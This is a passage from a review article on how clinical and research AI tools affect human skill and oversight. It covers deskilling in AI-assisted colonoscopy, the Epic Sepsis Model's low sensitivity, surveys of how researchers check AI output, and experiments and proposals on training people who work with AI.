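| Pedersen and colleagues | 7, inexperienced | After AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

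Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right, because an effect of AI on attention might fade once the doctor knows that no box will ever appear. This also fits Osmani's doubt that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and his suggestion that they may have changed their habits instead.

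The Norwegian trial might also have missed a loss like the Polish one. It excluded polyps under 5 mm, and most of the adenomas the Polish doctors stopped finding were probably small. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had over a year's more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in that phase.

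Neither study gives much evidence that using AI makes doctors better at finding polyps without it. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI (39.5%), but after it was taken away their adjusted detection rate was no different from their rate before AI (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The researchers had expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last. In Japan, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those with low rates did not change significantly. Three years of ordinary practice could explain the improvement, and nobody knows how these doctors would have done at a hospital with no AI.

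*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI, where the cancer rate was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually conspicuous, and boxes around tiny polyps seem unlikely to make doctors miss half of them. The patients were matched, not randomised, so the group without AI may have included more people with cancer from the start.

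For other specialties, Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for studies of how doctors performed without AI after using it, and cites only the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese studies had both appeared by then, so he may also have missed work in radiology or pathology. Based on the colonoscopy studies, a temporary drop in detection while doctors alternate between working with and without AI is plausible but unconfirmed. There is no good evidence so far of a lasting loss.

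### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Endoscopy centres record detection rates, so the Polish doctors could have known theirs. Users of the Epic Sepsis Model had no comparable figure for its performance. The model, sold by a maker of electronic health records, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

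According to Sánchez, an outside team eventually tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The rest follows by arithmetic:

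| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

Suppose a doctor examines the patient after every alert and always judges correctly whether it is sepsis. She will dismiss 159 false alarms and confirm 22 real cases, which is flawless work by the standards of human oversight. Reviewing alerts does not help the other 44 patients with sepsis, because the model did not flag them. She may well diagnose many of them from their symptoms, but then she has no reason to check whether the model had warned her.

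The false alarms don't reveal the problem either. A doctor expects a cautious alarm to go off too often, and she may accept that only about one alert in eight is correct if she thinks the alarm catches most cases of sepsis. She can't judge whether that trade-off is reasonable without knowing how many cases it catches.

She would struggle to find out from her own patients. If she looks after 50 a month, about three will have sepsis, and the model will typically flag one of them. A much better model, with 80% sensitivity, would still flag at most one of three about 10% of the time. Even if she kept count, she would need several months to tell the two models apart, and meanwhile she would probably blame the misses on unusual patients.

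### Monitoring that can find the misses

A hospital can answer the question fairly quickly by pooling its patients' records and comparing the model's alerts with a list of everyone who had sepsis. It needs to compile that list from diagnoses, laboratory results and treatment, without reference to the alerts. With 3,000 stays, the list would contain about 200 people. If the model had flagged a third of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be roughly 26% to 40%, well below 80%. The hospital should repeat the comparison regularly, because a model's accuracy can decline when patients or record-keeping change, even if the software doesn't.

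A hospital that monitors an algorithm has to measure the right thing. Sánchez describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs, which served as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs would have found the algorithm accurate. Researchers discovered the bias by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses. When they replaced cost with a measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

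Sánchez proposes that hospitals also track how often clinicians disagree with a system or override it, but acknowledges that nobody has validated this as a safety measure. A sudden change in the override rate could be an early sign of a problem. However, clinicians can only override alerts they receive, so the rate would have revealed little about the 44 missed patients.

Monitoring an AI model does not measure the skill of the clinicians who use it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with AI and without it as separate indicators, and the Polish centres' automatic switching between the two shows how to do this in routine work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before adoption and another 820 after. The four Polish centres together had slightly fewer, and no individual endoscopist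 would do nearly that many in three months.

### A laboratory's missing baseline

The sepsis example applies almost unchanged to AI tools that find patients for a trial, because coordinators normally check only the patients the tool lists. If ten hospitals use the same tool, it may miss the same kind of patient at every site. The sponsor could discover this by having people search a random sample of full records at several sites, including records of patients the tool did not list.

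MASAI's rule for assigning readers could also work in a laboratory. A team extracting data from trials might have one person check most reports and two people work independently on those the AI system rates as difficult. The Swedish researchers were able to test their rule against cancers that appeared later, but errors in a dataset rarely become apparent on their own. The laboratory would therefore have to extract a random sample of the "easy" reports twice to check whether the ratings are reliable.

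The colonoscopy findings apply best to research tasks that involve searching for something that may not be there, such as rare cells on a slide or relevant papers among thousands of abstracts. They apply less well to data extraction, which depends more on knowledge. A researcher might stop reading footnotes within three months, but she is unlikely to forget what a standard error is. Over longer periods, people can lose knowledge too. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost access to automated software after relying on it for more than a decade and no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

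Laboratories generally have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, which clinics can measure for each endoscopist before they adopt AI. Gartlehner and colleagues compared data extraction with and without Claude, but they did not test whether months of use made people worse at extracting data by themselves. To find out, a team would have to measure people's unaided performance before and after adoption.

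This would be easier for data extraction than for colonoscopy. If people get 15% of values wrong without AI, a team needs about 900 values before adoption and 900 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. At 70 values per trial report, that is 13 reports each time, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster within reports. The two sets of reports should be different but equally difficult, and someone who doesn't know when each extraction took place should judge the errors.

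To avoid the main weakness of the Polish study, a randomly chosen half of the team could start using the tool six months after the other half. If both halves got worse during those six months, the cause would probably be something other than the tool. The team could also test people twice after adoption, once while they still use the tool on most days and once after several weeks without it, since this difference in recent use may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The first test has to take place before anyone starts using the tool, because their earlier skill can't be measured afterwards.

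## What scientists and clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Few laboratories have measured how well their staff work without AI, but several groups have asked researchers how they use it, how they check it and what worries them. The researchers' answers also cover tasks that few experiments have examined, such as choosing what to study.

### What 17 scientists would hand over

In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds AI models and scientific tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences, recruited through a network built in earlier survey work. It asked where they would welcome help from AI agents, what could go wrong, and what safeguards they would need before using agents in their own studies.

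Many scientists would hand over time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and doing repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time they saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. They disagreed about how much to delegate. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not let AI come up with research ideas, while an anthropologist thought it could take over the routine write-up of methods and results. Some scientists welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work.

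Many scientists use AI to help choose research ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. These scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it.

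Ai2 grouped the interviewees' conditions for trusting an agent into five dimensions: validation (being able to check the work), privacy (protecting sensitive information), objectivity (recognising bias), accountability (knowing who would take responsibility for the findings) and transparency (seeing how the agent had reached those findings). An agent could give a correct answer and still fail on most of these, for example by opening confidential patient files without the researcher's authorisation.

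Several interviewees already checked AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worried about answers that sound confident but contain subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent omitted, though it can list only the papers it found and rejected.

The interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one is. If one scientist in ten held a particular view, a random sample of 17 would have about a one-in-six chance of including nobody who held it. These 17 were not a random sample, and Ai2 itself called the study exploratory, according to EconoTimes.

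### How researchers say they check

For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked researchers who program to describe one recent task and explain how they had decided that the AI tool's code was acceptable. The survey ran in July and August 2025. Nearly all the respondents worked at US universities, 29% were in the life sciences, and most used ChatGPT. The table shows the main checks in the 506 usable accounts. More than four in ten respondents described at least two checks.

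| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a previous or known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

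Running the code catches only some kinds of error. Suppose a researcher asks for code that combines a table of 200 trial patients with a table of their blood results, and 30 patients have no results. A common way of joining tables drops those 30 without an error message, so the analysis continues with 170 patients. She would notice if she counted the rows, or if she read the code and knew how that kind of join works.

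The percentages are probably too low, because people leave things out of short answers. Still, about a third of respondents said they regularly used code review in their work, and only 2% mentioned another person when describing how they checked the AI's code.

O'Brien and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers were more confident in themselves, although both groups reported similar checks. People's confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A supervisor therefore learns more by asking how a student checked a result than by asking whether the student is sure it is right.

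Researchers also admit to gaps in checking references. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, reports that 13 of 75 surveyed authors (17%) said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 27%, and some authors may not have admitted it. Peer review offers limited protection, since 23 of the 30 reviewers surveyed did not check references thoroughly.

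Usage records don't depend on memory or candour, but they are an imperfect measure of checking. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request required more expertise. Scientists may also have checked output from the other two-thirds, because a chat log doesn't show them opening a cited paper or running code elsewhere. Some of the follow-ups were requests for changes rather than checks. All three authors work for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.

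The features that people say would make them trust a system may not help them catch its errors. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent for analysing complex data, were willing to rely on the agent if it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. They could check its recommendations by following the citations. But in the experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with an LLM, physicians gave up correct answers much more often when the LLM's wrong answer came with a citation.

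### Worry about losing skills

Lenharo reports a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Her article does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. "Worried" could mean anything from slight unease to concern strong enough to make someone refuse to use a tool.

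For *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 people in Australia between September 2022 and March 2023. They asked each an open question about the biggest barrier to using AI to diagnose a common eye disease. Five of the 12 clinicians mentioned cost. Only one mentioned over-reliance, compared with three of the ten health-care leaders. One leader described people becoming "a bit blasé about re-checking" after a tool had worked well for a while.

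These results are compatible, because a doctor can worry about her skills when asked about them in a survey and still think cost is the main obstacle. The leaders were also talking about other people's skills, and they don't have to pay for a scanner out of a practice's budget.

Worry may have grown as AI has spread, but an earlier study differs too much from the 2026 survey in its participants and questions to measure a trend. In 2018 and 2019, McFarlane, Sadri and colleagues (2025), in *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education*, held focus groups with 56 doctors in specialist training at a New York hospital. Most had no experience with AI, and only one wondered whether depending on it could weaken clinical skills. But doctors in every specialty said humans would need to verify the results.

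Even a precise measure of worry wouldn't show whether skills had declined. The decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, if it was real, was too small for an individual doctor to notice, and a doctor could worry a great deal without having lost any skill.

### Access to training

In a 2025 global survey, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024, but only 27% believed they had adequate training in them (Aiken, 2026). *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers surveyed by the publisher Elsevier also doubted whether their institutions were ready for AI.

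The most detailed figures come from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where Schadler, Klopp and colleagues surveyed staff between April and June 2025 (*Knowledge and Use of Artificial Intelligence Among Oncology Faculty and Trainees*, 2026). Of 227 respondents, 58% used AI at least several times a month and 15% had never used it. Almost all (93%) said they would benefit from dedicated training in AI for research or clinical care. Most of those who had learned about AI had mainly taught themselves, but about half of all respondents did not know where to find resources for doing so.

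The second figure is probably more useful to the hospital than the first, because it is easy to agree that one would benefit from training. Only about one in ten eligible people took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Just 26 respondents were trainees, so the survey provides little information about the people with the most left to learn.

Respondents with more AI training were more confident that they could judge whether a dataset represented the right population. The share who were confident was 27% among those with no AI training, about 70% among those who had taken a course or certificate, and 92% among those with an advanced degree in AI. The training may have taught them to judge this, but Schadler and colleagues did not test whether they could. In O'Brien's survey, confidence poorly predicted even which checks people reported.

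"Training" in these surveys mostly means training in AI, not in the research skills needed to check its output. Ai2's interviewees also proposed training in AI use, and wanted enforced guidelines. Enforcement is difficult if people use AI outside their institution's systems. In a November 2025 survey of 150 bench scientists by the software company Sapio Sciences, 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

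### The apprentice's work

An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. EconoTimes reports that AI's effect on learning depends on the researcher and the task. Automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it without AI.

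Rob Brown, an experienced user who heads the scientific office at Sapio, told R&D World that he could build a database query in his sleep but never does any more, because he can type or speak a request instead. He may be right that he still could, but his account isn't a test of that skill. A new employee who starts with spoken requests would have no such skill to fall back on.

Trainees may not have the choice the biologist had. *Nature* interviewed more than 40 researchers who use AI. *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, a summary of the interviews on the Croatian news site Zimo, reports that AI is increasingly taking over routine coding and basic data analysis. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and staff without doctorates often do this work. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said the change was already happening because AI does such work much better than novice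 scientists. Hannah Wayment-Steele of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said hiring a research programmer would have been an excellent idea five years ago, but she no longer saw the need.

The same reasoning can affect whom a laboratory trains. Nanshu Lu of the University of Texas said that people there had become much more cautious about taking on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, partly because of uncertain funding and definitely because of AI. Her colleague Claus Wilke warned that a university might temporarily get more research for its money this way, but that the development of new scientists could collapse. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* describes an essay with a similar warning, that automating routine research tasks could weaken the training of future scientists.

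Wilke's concern is plausible, because much of what a senior researcher needs to review an analysis comes from having done many analyses, badly at first and then correctly. The interviews are weaker evidence of how far the change has gone, because they include no count of posts and no comparison of hiring between laboratories that use AI heavily and others. Lu also attributes the change partly to funding. Some routine work teaches very little after the first few attempts, so losing the next few hundred might do no harm.

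The more hopeful view is that senior scientists will have more time to teach. *AI in Science*, a Google-led study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verifying outputs, which suggests that laboratories will need more people who can judge results. But estimates of time saved can be unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers.

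Self-reports are useful for what people can observe about themselves. A laboratory could ask each trainee to record for a month which analyses they did without AI, which they did with it, and which they only reviewed. Trainees can report this fairly accurately, and the supervisor would see whether anyone had stopped practising a skill. To measure how well trainees catch errors, the supervisor could plant 40 errors in an output and ask each trainee, before they check it, how many they expect to find. If a trainee expects to find 35 and finds 20, both learn that the trainee overestimated their ability, which a questionnaire alone could not have shown.

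## Studies of training and of learning with AI

When a trainee catches only 20 of 40 planted errors, her supervisor has to work out why before deciding what to teach. If she never learned what a standard error is, she needs to acquire the skill. If she knows but doesn't think to question the number on the screen, she needs to learn to judge AI outputs. If she knew five years ago but has since stopped extracting data herself, she needs to keep the skill in use. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on acquiring skills with AI at hand, very few on teaching people to judge outputs, and almost none on keeping skills up.

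### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave them a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

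The engineers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others about 65%. (Anthropic, which supported the study, gives 67% in its summary, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65% better.) The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without AI.

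The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

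| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
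| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. Nobody assigned people to these rows, and the engineers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the difference doesn't establish that asking for explanations cancels the harm. Only two people used the method that scored 86%, which is far too few to recommend it.

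The people who kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code were the slowest and scored worst. Researchers probably often do something similar, pasting each error message back into a chatbot until the script runs. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, running the code was by far the most common check.

### When the tutor goes away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with their usual books and notes (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without guardrails generative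 AI can harm education*).

Fan (2026) collects the results of this and several similar experiments in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and the hint-giving version by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% below those who had never had one, while the group with hints showed no detectable loss. Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to pupils using the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

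A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that the chatbot was helping pupils learn. Fan uses a simple definition to separate the two quantities:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems. Y is a separate quantity, the quality of the work they produce with AI. In most laboratories, the supervisor sees Y every week but never measures ΔK, the change in unaided ability from K₀ to K₁.

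AI doesn't always lower ΔK. Among the experiments Fan describes, the closest to a direct counterexample is by Contractor and Reyes (2026), who gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and then tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. By contrast, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Another group led by a Liu ran trials with 1,222 participants and also found that AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked it for solutions.

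An AI system can also assess the learner's work instead of doing it. Kumar et al. (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures. Giving learners direct guidance is sometimes better than leaving them to struggle. Alsaiari et al. (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback over a semester, and students who received specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect.

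The obvious explanation for this pattern is that people learn the parts of a task that they do themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate but notes that no experiment has tested it directly. Researchers can randomise which tool a person gets, but not how much the person thinks. For example, a pupil can click through hints without reading them, while two of Shen and Tamkin's engineers had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

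### How close this is to biomedical research

None of these experiments taught anyone to do biomedical research. They lasted from under an hour to a semester, whereas an apprenticeship in research takes years, and most of the tasks had known answers. Pupils practising for an exam are especially unlike doctoral students, who choose their subjects and will need the skill for their own theses.

The experiment with programmers comes closest to biomedical research. A researcher learning a new software package to analyse survival times is in nearly the same position as those engineers, and much of checking an AI-written analysis is finding bugs. The quiz came only minutes after the task, though. An engineer who scored 39% might have understood Trio after a month of using it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't settle this. The tools have also changed, and Shen and Tamkin suspected that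 the loss would be greater with agents that write code without detailed questions from the user, because some people seemed to learn while working out what to ask.

There is little medical evidence on acquiring skills with AI. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, describe a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors and agreed with one another 22% more when they used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. Oettl and colleagues take this as evidence that AI can improve trainees' skills. As they describe it, though, the residents had the tool at the time, so the result reflects their performance with it. Finding out whether they had learned anything would require a test without the tool.

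For now, much of the argument depends on Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 programmers. Heidari and Mohseni cite its results in support of keeping AI away from junior researchers at first, and Emami and colleagues cite them as a reason to worry about deskilling among scientists. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently from older ones, but its data can't show that AI is the cause, so it cites Shen and Tamkin for causal evidence. The experiment was careful and its main result is plausible, but the three papers' agreement amounts to one piece of evidence because they all rely on the same 52 people.

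### Can a course teach people to catch errors?

In the trial that comes up most often here, researchers planted errors in GPT-4's answers, and all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to Sánchez, trained physicians were still misled.

The trained physicians still did worse when the advice was faulty, but this doesn't show that the training failed, because the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that trained physicians score 85% with sound advice and 70% with faulty advice. If untrained physicians would have dropped from 85% to 55%, the course halved the damage. If they would have dropped to 70%, it made no difference, and if they would have dropped only to 75%, it made things worse. The trial's result is compatible with all three. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to faulty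 advice, which should concern any hospital that relies on a course as its only safeguard.

A better trial would randomise people to training or no training, then give both groups some right and some wrong outputs. It would not need to be very large. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians gave up about 35% of their right answers when the LLM was wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 25%, researchers would need about 330 cases in each group where the physician is initially right and the LLM is wrong. That is 33 physicians with ten such cases each, or somewhat more because answers from the same physician tend to be similar. The right outputs matter as much as the wrong ones, because a course that only made people suspicious would lead them to reject more wrong outputs but also more right ones.

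None of the nine studies that Sánchez appraises in detail makes this comparison. He chose studies selectively and didn't search specifically for training, so such a trial may exist. But many institutions recommend AI literacy without evidence from such a trial, and the EU made it a legal duty. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper for the European transplant society, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) call AI literacy essential for meaningful adoption, based on discussion among experts and a survey of members.

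General warnings may do little. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. A course that warns physicians about automation bias is an example of such training. Knowledge of the subject may protect people better, as it seemed to for the radiology residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. In the blood-pressure example, an hour on standard errors would probably have helped the researcher more than an hour on how language models work.

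AI-specific knowledge can still help a reviewer decide where to look. Someone who knows that extraction tools often enter "not reported" for data that are in the paper will check those entries first. This knowledge is about particular tools and errors, so instructors could test whether students had learned it.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

To expose trainees to the system's failures, an instructor could also plant errors in some AI outputs and have trainees review the outputs without being told which are wrong. The instructor would then reveal the errors, and the group would discuss how they could have spotted each one from the output. The hope is that trainees who have accepted a fluent wrong answer, and then seen why it was wrong, will recognise the next one.

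The experiments with planted errors described earlier don't test whether failure-exposure training works, because the researchers used the errors to measure how people behave and did not check whether the same people did better later. To test the training, researchers could give half of a group of trainees a session with failures and a discussion, and the other half an equally long session with only correct outputs. Several weeks later, both halves would review new outputs with different errors. Until someone does this with clinicians or researchers, failure-exposure training is a reasonable idea without direct evidence.

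Training with planted errors could also backfire. A trainee who has spent an afternoon on outputs that are wrong half the time may later reject too many correct outputs from a tool that is wrong only once in fifty times. Or she may learn to spot only the errors that her instructor thought of.

### Practice without AI

El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want hospitals to schedule AI-off practice, meaning sessions without any digital aids, in which trainees would have to accept some inefficiency. They acknowledge that evidence is limited on how AI causes deskilling, when it happens and to whom. They don't test the sessions, and the source they cite for them is a web article from an institute concerned with human expertise.

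Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish endoscopists worked without it on many days and still found fewer adenomas than before, if that fall was real. Practice sessions could work better because they would give doctors feedback on the adenomas they miss, which they don't get in ordinary work.

In aviation, the older model, autopilots do much of the flying on commercial flights, but pilots still have to practise flying by hand and pass regular simulator checks. Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that operators of industrial plants should take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. But she noted that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen.

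A laboratory would have trouble copying this arrangement. A simulator shows at once whether the pilot has landed safely, but when a researcher reanalyses a dataset, somebody needs to have worked out the right answer beforehand. Flying by hand in practice sessions prepares a pilot for the autopilot disconnecting, and practising without AI would similarly prepare a researcher for a model refusing a task. Neither exercise directly trains a person to notice that a system is still running but is subtly wrong.

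Periodic tests without AI measure whether a researcher's skill has declined, and may also help to preserve it. Fan describes a well-established finding that people remember more when they have to retrieve knowledge and correct their own mistakes. But nobody has established how often researchers would need such tests, or whether taking one every few months would prevent any loss of skill from using AI in between.

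Whoever runs the sessions also has to make sure that people work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and confirmed compliance from screen recordings. The pilot participants were paid crowd workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, and a doctoral student has more at stake. Even so, a laboratory should hold its no-AI tests in a supervised room.

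### What supervisors should do, according to four proposals

Several groups have proposed ways to teach people who use AI, but none has shown that its method works. Suppose a student asks a model to analyse a trial that some patients left early. The model fills in each missing blood pressure with the patient's last recorded reading. This assumes that someone who left in week 4 would have had the same blood pressure in week 12, which is often doubtful.

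In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) set out a framework for supervising trainees who use AI. As Oettl and colleagues describe it, the supervisor first looks at how the trainee works with the system. In "centaur" use, the trainee keeps some parts of the task and hands over others, while in "cyborg" use she and the system work closely together on every part. The supervisor then teaches her to notice a leap of faith, a point where she would have to accept an output she can't fully retrace, and to pause there and evaluate the output deliberately. The student in the example reaches such a point when she sees complete data for patients who had left and can't say where the numbers came from.

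Abdulnour and colleagues also recognise that the trainee may know the AI system better than her supervisor does, so the supervisor has to learn the tool and teach its use at the same time. In research, the two could divide the work. The trainee can show what the model did, and the supervisor, even without knowing the tool, can ask whether the assumption about week 12 is believable.

Mirończuk summarises a set of three skills proposed by Lin and Sohail (2026):

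- Strategic direction is deciding whether and when to use a model. The student might let it draw the graphs but choose the treatment of missing data herself.
- Critical discernment is evaluating what the model produces. She would have to recognise that it carried the last value forward, and what this assumes.
- Systematic calibration is validating an output in order to accept, revise or reject it. She could rerun the analysis with two other methods for missing data and see whether the result holds.

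Despite their grand names, these skills are close to what a good supervisor already teaches about any method. The names are useful mainly as a reminder that a course on writing prompts covers only a little of these skills. The second skill also depends almost entirely on knowing some statistics.

Giorgino (2026), in *AI and the PI*, writes as the head of a computational biophysics group (a PI is a principal investigator). He argues that a laboratory produces researchers as well as results, and that AI makes it possible to get the results without the researchers. A student who mostly relays his questions to a tool contributes little that he couldn't get himself. He offers five principles, which he calls provisional:

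1. Say whether the task is mainly for production or for learning. An urgent analysis by a familiar method can go largely to AI, but one that a student is supposed to learn from should not.
2. Use more AI where errors are cheap to find and less where they are hard to find or would change the scientific interpretation. Reformatting a table is at one end, and handling missing data is near the other.
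3. Report the path as well as the result, including the main assumptions, the approaches that someone rejected and why, the remaining uncertainty, and what AI contributed. Full chat transcripts are too long and rarely contain this.
4. Make sure that someone in the laboratory can explain, test, modify and justify everything important that it produces.
5. Base confidence on controls and independent reasoning, because a model's confident wording is no evidence.

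The third principle probably offers the most benefit for the effort it takes. A student who never considered alternatives will struggle to list the approaches she rejected. She could ask a model to write the list, so it would help for a supervisor to ask her about it in person.

Heidari and Mohseni go furthest, proposing that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can do and assess them independently. These parts are choosing questions, reading the core literature, choosing and carrying out methods, correcting errors, interpreting results and working out arguments. Senior colleagues would judge when a student is competent, without requiring a fixed number of repetitions, and the student could then rely more on AI. Heidari and Mohseni would apply rules about the order of work only in courses, examinations and supervised training, where someone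 can see whether students follow them.

The experiments reasonably support keeping AI from doing a student's work while she is learning. They give much less support for forbidding her to ask it questions, since Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked for explanations benefited from them. Heidari and Mohseni's advice leaves room for such questions because it mainly concerns automating research tasks, not using AI as a tutor. A laboratory that turned the advice into a complete ban could lose the benefit of those explanations.

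### A doctoral student learns to analyse a trial

Suppose a doctoral student joins a group that studies high blood pressure and has to learn to analyse trial data. Her supervisor combines these proposals into one programme. The hours in the table are rough guesses, and the last column covers evidence from any field, because nobody has tested any of these steps on people learning to analyse clinical trials.

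| Step | Student's time | Supervisor's time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test at the start | 3 hours | 1 hour | Tested as a way to measure skill |
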